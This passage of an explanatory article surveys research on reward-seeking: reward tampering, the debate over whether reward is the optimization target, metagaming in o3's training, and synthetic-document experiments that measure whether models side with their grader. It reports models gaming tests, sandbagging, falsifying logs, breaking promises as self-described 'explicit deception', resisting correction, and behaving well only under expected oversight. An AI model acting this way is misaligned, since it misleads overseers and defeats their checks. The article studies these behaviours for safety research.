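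*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example of how learning an objective can go wrong without such a safeguard. An agent is supposed to learn whether its task is to gather rocks or diamonds, but it discovers that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction.

### Whether training makes reward a goal

All of this assumes that the agent tries to maximise its reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training by reward generally doesn't produce such an agent. He is writing about *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. PPO, the method used to train the CoinRun agents, is one of them.

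According to Turner, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training, but no past reward has strengthened a tendency to seek the button. The robot may even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

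A common counterargument is that training selects policies that earn a lot of reward, so it should favour those that aim for reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours agents that seek red objects. He also points to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main aim.

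The CoinRun results support Turner on this point, since those agents learned to seek something that accompanied reward. But that wasn't what the designer wanted either, so the results are less reassuring about the outcome.

Paul Christiano disagreed with Turner in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to do better than trying to complete the task, so training should favour that policy over time. In another comment, Lukas Finnveden added that this matters most when reward and task completion often differ slightly. If people rate an agent's work, the agent can almost always do a little better by predicting what they will rate highly. The CoinRun agents changed objective when ignoring the coin lost them only a small part of their reward, which suggests that slight differences can matter. However, a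 small network can recognise a coin much more easily than the process that produces its reward.

Steven Byrnes commented that he preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, in which an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. If completing the task and getting the reward coincide in early examples, the agent might come to want the completed task, the reward or both. If it comes to want the completed task and understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

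Cohen responded to the objection in his interview with Hear This Idea. He argued that an agent that has to learn a series of new video games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. It can then try to influence that observation, whether or not anyone says that it "wants reward". He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at earning reward without trying to. He considers evolution a slow process that tests designs only in the real world. Reinforcement learning with a world model can also train a policy on imagined situations, including ones where pursuing the things that usually accompany reward no longer earns any.

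Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Cohen would describe a chess program as believing that reward comes from winning, and others would say it just wants to win. He thinks these descriptions mean the same thing, and both describe an agent for which the third assumption fails. If training usually produces such agents, his argument is valid but rarely applies.

Turner's objection is strongest for a policy that stops learning after training and never has to work out a new goal from its rewards. It is much weaker for an agent that explicitly predicts its future reward and plans to maximise it. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent of this kind, would seize control of its reward, though he doesn't think real training produces anything like it. The writer gwern, however, considers reward the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, according to the forum post *when is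 reward ever the optimization target*.

Even a policy-gradient method can produce an agent that pursues the signal if it is easy to reach during training. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO could relieve their own "needs" directly, and in both tasks they did this instead of solving the task, although solving it would have earned more reward. A modest penalty for this shortcut was enough to make them solve the task again. The result fits Turner's account, since he accepts that an agent that happens to press the button early in training will learn to press it more often. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would plan to reach a signal it had never controlled.

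Language models are a harder case for Turner's objection. They learn from enormous amounts of text before any training by reward, including text about rewards, graders and how developers train AI. A model may therefore already have computations related to reward, which training by reward could then strengthen. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't yet tried to analyse this case.

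## Language models that reason about what their grader wants

A language model has been trained on a lot of text about exams and marking schemes before a grader scores its first answer. Even if a prompt describes only the task, such as a coding exercise with hidden tests, the model can learn from its scores what the grader tends to reward.

### How scored tasks teach a model about its grader

Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the largest number in a list, but doesn't say whether it should return nothing or report an error when the list is empty. If the hidden tests require it to return nothing in 80% of such tasks, a model that has learned this pattern passes 80% of the time, while one that chooses at random passes half the time. The first model has in effect learned a feedback model, although nobody described the grader to it. This also helps users, because the tests probably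 reflect what most programmers want.

When a test is wrong, the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If the tests contradict the request in 3% of tasks, a model that always follows the request can pass at most 97% of tasks, while a model that predicts the tests can pass all of them. This difference may be enough for training to favour the second model, since a similarly small difference changed what the CoinRun agent pursued.

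Predicting the grader also helps in every task, whereas the requests differ from one task to the next. For this reason, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect that more reinforcement learning will make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Their definition of a grader includes the process that scores the model in training, an automated test afterwards, and a monitor that watches the model in use.

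An agent can therefore use a feedback model to work out what its overseer wants, as in the earlier cases, or to pick whichever answer will score best. Only the second use is reward-seeking. A high score isn't enough to show reward-seeking, since an agent can also earn rewards through habits that involve no idea of a grader, as Turner argued.

Moving the coin could correct the CoinRun agent's objective because the reward moved with the coin. Developers can't separate the reward from the grader in this way, since the grader sets the reward in every training task. A model that predicts its grader correctly gets the full reward, so training doesn't discourage the strategy.

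### Metagaming in o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (March 2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how often a model writes about how others will score or monitor it. Schoen works at Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI, which published the paper. They mainly examined OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before it answers. They looked at a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training.

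They use *metagaming* to mean a model's thinking about how it will be scored or monitored, when this lies "outside of the narrative of the scenario". The word comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model asked to repair a program is metagaming if it wonders which hidden tests will run afterwards. Thinking about the tests doesn't count if the prompt already contains everything there is to know about them. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and it can be wrong about what earns a reward.

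An automated monitor marked the chains of thought that contained metagaming. Their share rose during training, both on tests of whether the model behaves well and on hard engineering tasks. A narrower measure included only remarks showing that the model thought its alignment was being tested. These stayed at zero on the engineering tasks but rose from 2% to 20.6% on the behaviour tests, although this stage of training included no such tests.

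In a test that puts the model under pressure to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In another test, incentives did matter. When the researchers told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, it reasoned about being evaluated more and more as training went on. When they told it that a score below the threshold would block deployment, they saw no such increase.

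The model also began using words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. The researchers noticed this only after reading many transcripts by hand. A search for words like "grader" would have missed part of the trend.

OpenAI later gave o3 safety training. The table compares the model at the end of the capabilities stage with the released version on three tests. In the first, the model faces an impossible programming task and may falsely report that it has finished. In the second, it may deliberately do badly to avoid the consequences of a high score.

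| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Deliberately low scores | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsified logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row may mean that the model learned to be honest for good reasons, or that it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

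They state that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm" and consider it useful for many kinds of task. For example, a programmer who thinks about how a client will check some code is doing the job properly. They found no signs of a malicious character in the model, and it rarely succeeded in cheating during this part of its training. In one test, it reasoned more and more about oversight, with no net change in how often it misbehaved.

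Researchers worry about metagaming because a model has to reason about oversight before it can evade it, and a model that behaves well only because it expects a check may behave differently without one. In samples of recent real use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations within OpenAI with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in public conversations. The two samples may involve different models, so the rates aren't comparable.

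### What a transcript can show

Published criticism of the study starts with its definition of metagaming. A model receives only text, which doesn't mark where the scenario ends. Two people may send almost the same request for a program, but one may want the model to consider how the program will be tested, since the tests settle what "working" means, while the other considers any thought of a test to be outside the task. The model can tell them apart only by reasoning about who wrote the prompt and why, which may itself count as metagaming. On this view, the measure partly reflects a gap between what the researchers meant and what they wrote.

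The criticism focuses on a transcript in which o3 had to answer whether a benchmark question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", a phrase that can mean several things. The model tried to identify which dataset the question came from, much as a person might try to work out what an examiner meant. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had themselves presented this transcript as a case where the chain of thought doesn't show why the model answered as it did. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to treat such reasoning as a warning sign.

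The critics are right that a high rate of metagaming isn't a fault in itself. But unclear prompts can't easily explain the increase, because the researchers gave the same tests to successive versions of the same model. Some transcripts are also clearer than the one about the benchmark question. In one, the prompt prohibited using code for a calculation. The model understood the instruction, but decided to comply because it concluded that someone would find out if it used code.

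Even a clear transcript may not show what caused an action. A model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, or write about its grader and then do what it would have done anyway. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. To get a measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

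### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt, but this works badly with capable models. They may not believe an odd claim, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain style of code, or may recognise that they are being tested. In one trial, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, so what looked like loyalty to users was reward-seeking.

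Højmark and colleagues instead used *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on invented documents that all treat some claim as true. The method works in four steps:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the claim holds.
2. A language model extracts individual facts from the description.
3. It expands these into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
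4. The researchers train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as it did with ordinary text in its first training.

The documents describe what somebody prefers or rewards but never how an AI behaves. If they described an AI's behavior, the model might copy it.

The first claims concerned three harmless choices in the programming language Python: whether to build a list with a one-line *comprehension* or a longer *loop*, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether to handle errors or let them stop the program. The researchers picked these choices because they come up in many tasks and neither option is correct in general.

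They attributed the preferences to four *authorities*: the automated grader that scores code in training, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European Union law. The law served as a comparison, since a model has little reason to follow it when writing code.

### Belief transfer

In the first version of the experiment, the documents described only one authority's preference. A model that wrote more comprehensions after learning that its grader rewards them seemed to be seeking reward.

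The researchers tried this on models they had trained to please one particular authority. Each model changed its style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, although a model that aims to please OpenAI's leadership should have responded most strongly to documents about the leadership. After reading that European law required comprehensions, the model trained to please the leadership reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

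Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*, meaning that a model learns what one authority prefers and uses it to infer what another wants. The inference can be sound, because companies build graders partly to reflect what users want, and company leaders usually want to obey the law. Suppose a model thinks users are equally likely to prefer comprehensions or loops, but knows that graders' preferences match users' 90% of the time. When it learns that the grader rewards comprehensions, it should raise its probability that users prefer them from 0.5 to 0.9. A model that aims only to satisfy users should then switch to comprehensions.

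This is the reasoning behind inverse reward design, in which a robot treats a reward function as evidence of its designer's wishes. An experiment that counted every response to the grader's preferences as reward-seeking would therefore penalize a model for using rewards as its overseer would hope.

The first version could provide only weak evidence of whether a model seeks reward. Suppose a reward-seeking model would write a comprehension 95% of the time after reading the documents, and a model that serves users would do so 90% of the time. If both kinds of model were equally likely at first, then by Bayes' rule, seeing a comprehension raises the probability of reward-seeking from 0.5 to only 0.51.

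The researchers solved this by giving the grader and users opposite preferences. The documents now state that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops, so the model no longer has to guess what users want from what the grader rewards. If a model that serves users now writes comprehensions only 10% of the time, seeing a comprehension raises the probability of reward-seeking to about 0.90.

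Belief transfer may also be partly a side effect of the finetuning. A model that has just learned a preference from thousands of documents may attribute it to other authorities without any reasoning. A more precise way of editing beliefs might avoid this. Opposite preferences help whether or not the transfer is a side effect.

They don't remove every innocent explanation. If a company's leaders praise one thing and its grader rewards another, a person might reasonably conclude that the reward shows what the leaders really want. A model that made this inference would side with the grader to serve the leaders. The method assumes the model takes the documents about both authorities at face value.

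### The log-odds gap

A model might write comprehensions out of habit, whatever it believes. For each pair of authorities, the researchers therefore finetuned two copies of the model. One learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − logit R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

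where R is the share of answers that contain comprehensions, and logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with users. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, however fond it is of comprehensions.

The researchers use odds because a difference between percentages makes changes near 0% and 100% look small. A rise from 50% to 75% triples the odds, from 1 to 3, and adds 1.1 to the logit. A rise from 90% to 96.4% is only 6.4 percentage points, but it also triples the odds, from 9 to 27. The researchers calculate R as if they had seen one extra answer with the feature and one without, which keeps the logit finite when all or none of the answers have the feature.

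### Tests on models with known targets

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they collected examples in which the model followed the chosen authority because it was instructed to. They then removed the instruction, rewrote the reasoning as if the model wanted to please that authority for its own sake, and trained the model on the edited examples.

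On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three models. For example, when the documents set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies.

Across four sets of coding tasks, the method mostly gave the right answer, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader on three of them. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked less well than the other two training runs. When asked directly, the user-pleasing model named users as its target 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time.

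That explanation is plausible, but it makes a single gap hard to interpret. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence. If the documents about the grader happened to be more convincing than those about users, that would affect every version that reads them, so it couldn't easily produce a difference between versions. The user-pleasing model's gap had moved towards users compared with the original's, as expected.

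### How o3 changed during training

The researchers then tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in the capabilities training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They finetuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the opposing authority was users, the leadership or European law. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, which counts against the idea that later versions simply absorbed the documents better or paid more attention to all authorities. The researchers also checked other explanations, including longer reasoning, and none accounted for the change.

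The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise. The evidence was mixed on two other tasks, possibly because the model recalled the documents less often on them.

Because a preference for double quotes is harmless, the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its programming task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

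| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The log-odds gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and went ahead because it expected the grader to reward a finished task. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was, but it conflicts with the innocent explanation that the model was guessing at the leadership's real wishes.

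In the 9% condition, the late version kept its promise although it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty seems to have depended on what the grader rewarded, which makes the 9% less reassuring. Before any of this finetuning, the late version already broke the promise at a rate close to 87%, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour.

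Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made it keep promises more often in general, so the difference between the two columns is more meaningful than either figure alone. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

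These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. They also come from a single training run.

### Models trained to exploit their tests

A model that cheats on coding tests may have learned only a narrow trick that once earned rewards, or it may have learned to look for whatever the grader rewards. To find out which, Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both models had learned to exploit the tests.

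The table shows the average percentage-point difference in how often the two copies used comprehensions on short Python tasks. It combines the results for the grader against each of the three other authorities.

| Model | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned how these models had learned to cheat, and comprehensions have nothing to do with cheating. The training seems to have taught the models something more general than a narrow trick, since a narrow trick would not have made them more responsive to a grader's coding preferences.

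The effect on Kimi K2.5 was much smaller. This is consistent with Redwood's independent impression that the model had internalized its training less. However, the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, so a model from another company may not have connected them with itself.

The researchers suggest that developers could track the gap while they train a model. A sudden rise might mean that the grader is rewarding something the model recognises as unintended. A small gap on a new model would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it isn't using what it learned from the documents. In early experiments, models could recite what they had learned but didn't use it when they wrote code, and the researchers had to adjust the method repeatedly. Future models might also notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide how they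 would act on it.

Most results come from one finetuned copy per condition. When the researchers repeated one condition five times with an earlier version of the method, the share of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%. This range probably understates the variation because the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, but the main effects are far larger.

### Awareness of the grader that a model doesn't express

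Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how a grader will score its outputs. Anthropic found only modest effects on the model's behaviour but considers the trend worth watching.

Some of this awareness never appears in the chain of thought. Researchers can look for it in a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it works. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of Opus 4.8's training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

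A model can be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness. The evidence that awareness affects behaviour is stronger for a later model, Claude Fable 5. Its activations distinguished training tasks that were easier to exploit from those that were harder, and this distinction grew during training, as did the model's unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers altered the activations to suppress the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had been helping it earn rewards.

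Like finetuning on synthetic documents, this experiment changes something inside the model and observes the effect. Altering activations can disrupt other abilities, which would also lower the reward, while finetuning can change more than the intended belief. Because these weaknesses differ, it is useful that both methods suggest the models' behaviour depends partly on a representation of their grader.

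### Reasoning about what training will do

Each reward in training helps shape later versions of the model. A model whose reasoning accounts for this could choose its actions partly for their effect on those versions, as well as on its next score. It might do so to protect goals that it infers its developers want.

Steven Byrnes raised a similar possibility in reply to Turner. Such reasoning could be harmless or even helpful if a grader contains a mistake and the model has understood its developers correctly. But it could also preserve bad goals, because a model that has misunderstood its developers may be just as confident, and would then prevent rewards from correcting its mistake.

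The synthetic documents can't show whether a model is protecting a goal in this way. Højmark and colleagues distinguish *terminal* reward-seeking, in which a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake, from *instrumental* reward-seeking, in which it wants approval to protect some other goal from change. Both kinds of model follow the grader's preferences while a grader is present, so both have a positive gap. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what a model would do if the grader's approval no longer affected its future.

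### When no grader is present

A model in everyday use often has a user but no grader. If it learned to do what earns the grader's approval, rather than what users want, it no longer has anything to aim for, and its training doesn't determine what it will do instead.

A model without its usual grader might act as if that grader were present, which would often be good enough. It might also guess that a monitor is watching and try to satisfy the monitor. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model handling sensitive data may conclude that nobody is recording its actions. If it has behaved well only because it expected to be checked, it may then behave badly. A model that sought approval only to protect another goal would no longer have a reason to seek approval.

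Monitored MDPs make precise the difference between a model that serves its user and one that seeks reward, because they assume that behaviour has the same reward whether or not anyone is watching. This assumption holds for a model that serves its user, since an answer is still helpful or harmful when nobody scores it. It fails for a reward-seeking model because the reward is a grader's approval, which doesn't exist without a grader.

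Ordinary tests may not reveal whether a model's goal is to help or to get reward, because a reward-seeking model that recognises what the grader rewards can do as well as one whose goal is to help. Further training may not solve the problem either. If developers penalise a model for lying in a test, it may learn to value honesty, or it may learn only that graders reward honesty in such situations. The results from the impossible programming task are consistent with the second possibility, since o3 reasoned about its grader almost as often after safety training as before.

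Evidence from everyday use is more encouraging. One critic of the research on metagaming, who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day for programming, reported never having seen it cheat, although METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The critic's report is one person's experience, but it fits the view of Højmark and colleagues that reward-seeking depends on the situation and may be strongest in tasks that resemble a model's training. A conversation about how to design a program looks very different from a scored exercise, but an agent that works unsupervised for hours towards a numerical target is in a situation much more like its training, even if the user who set the target cares about something the number doesn't measure.
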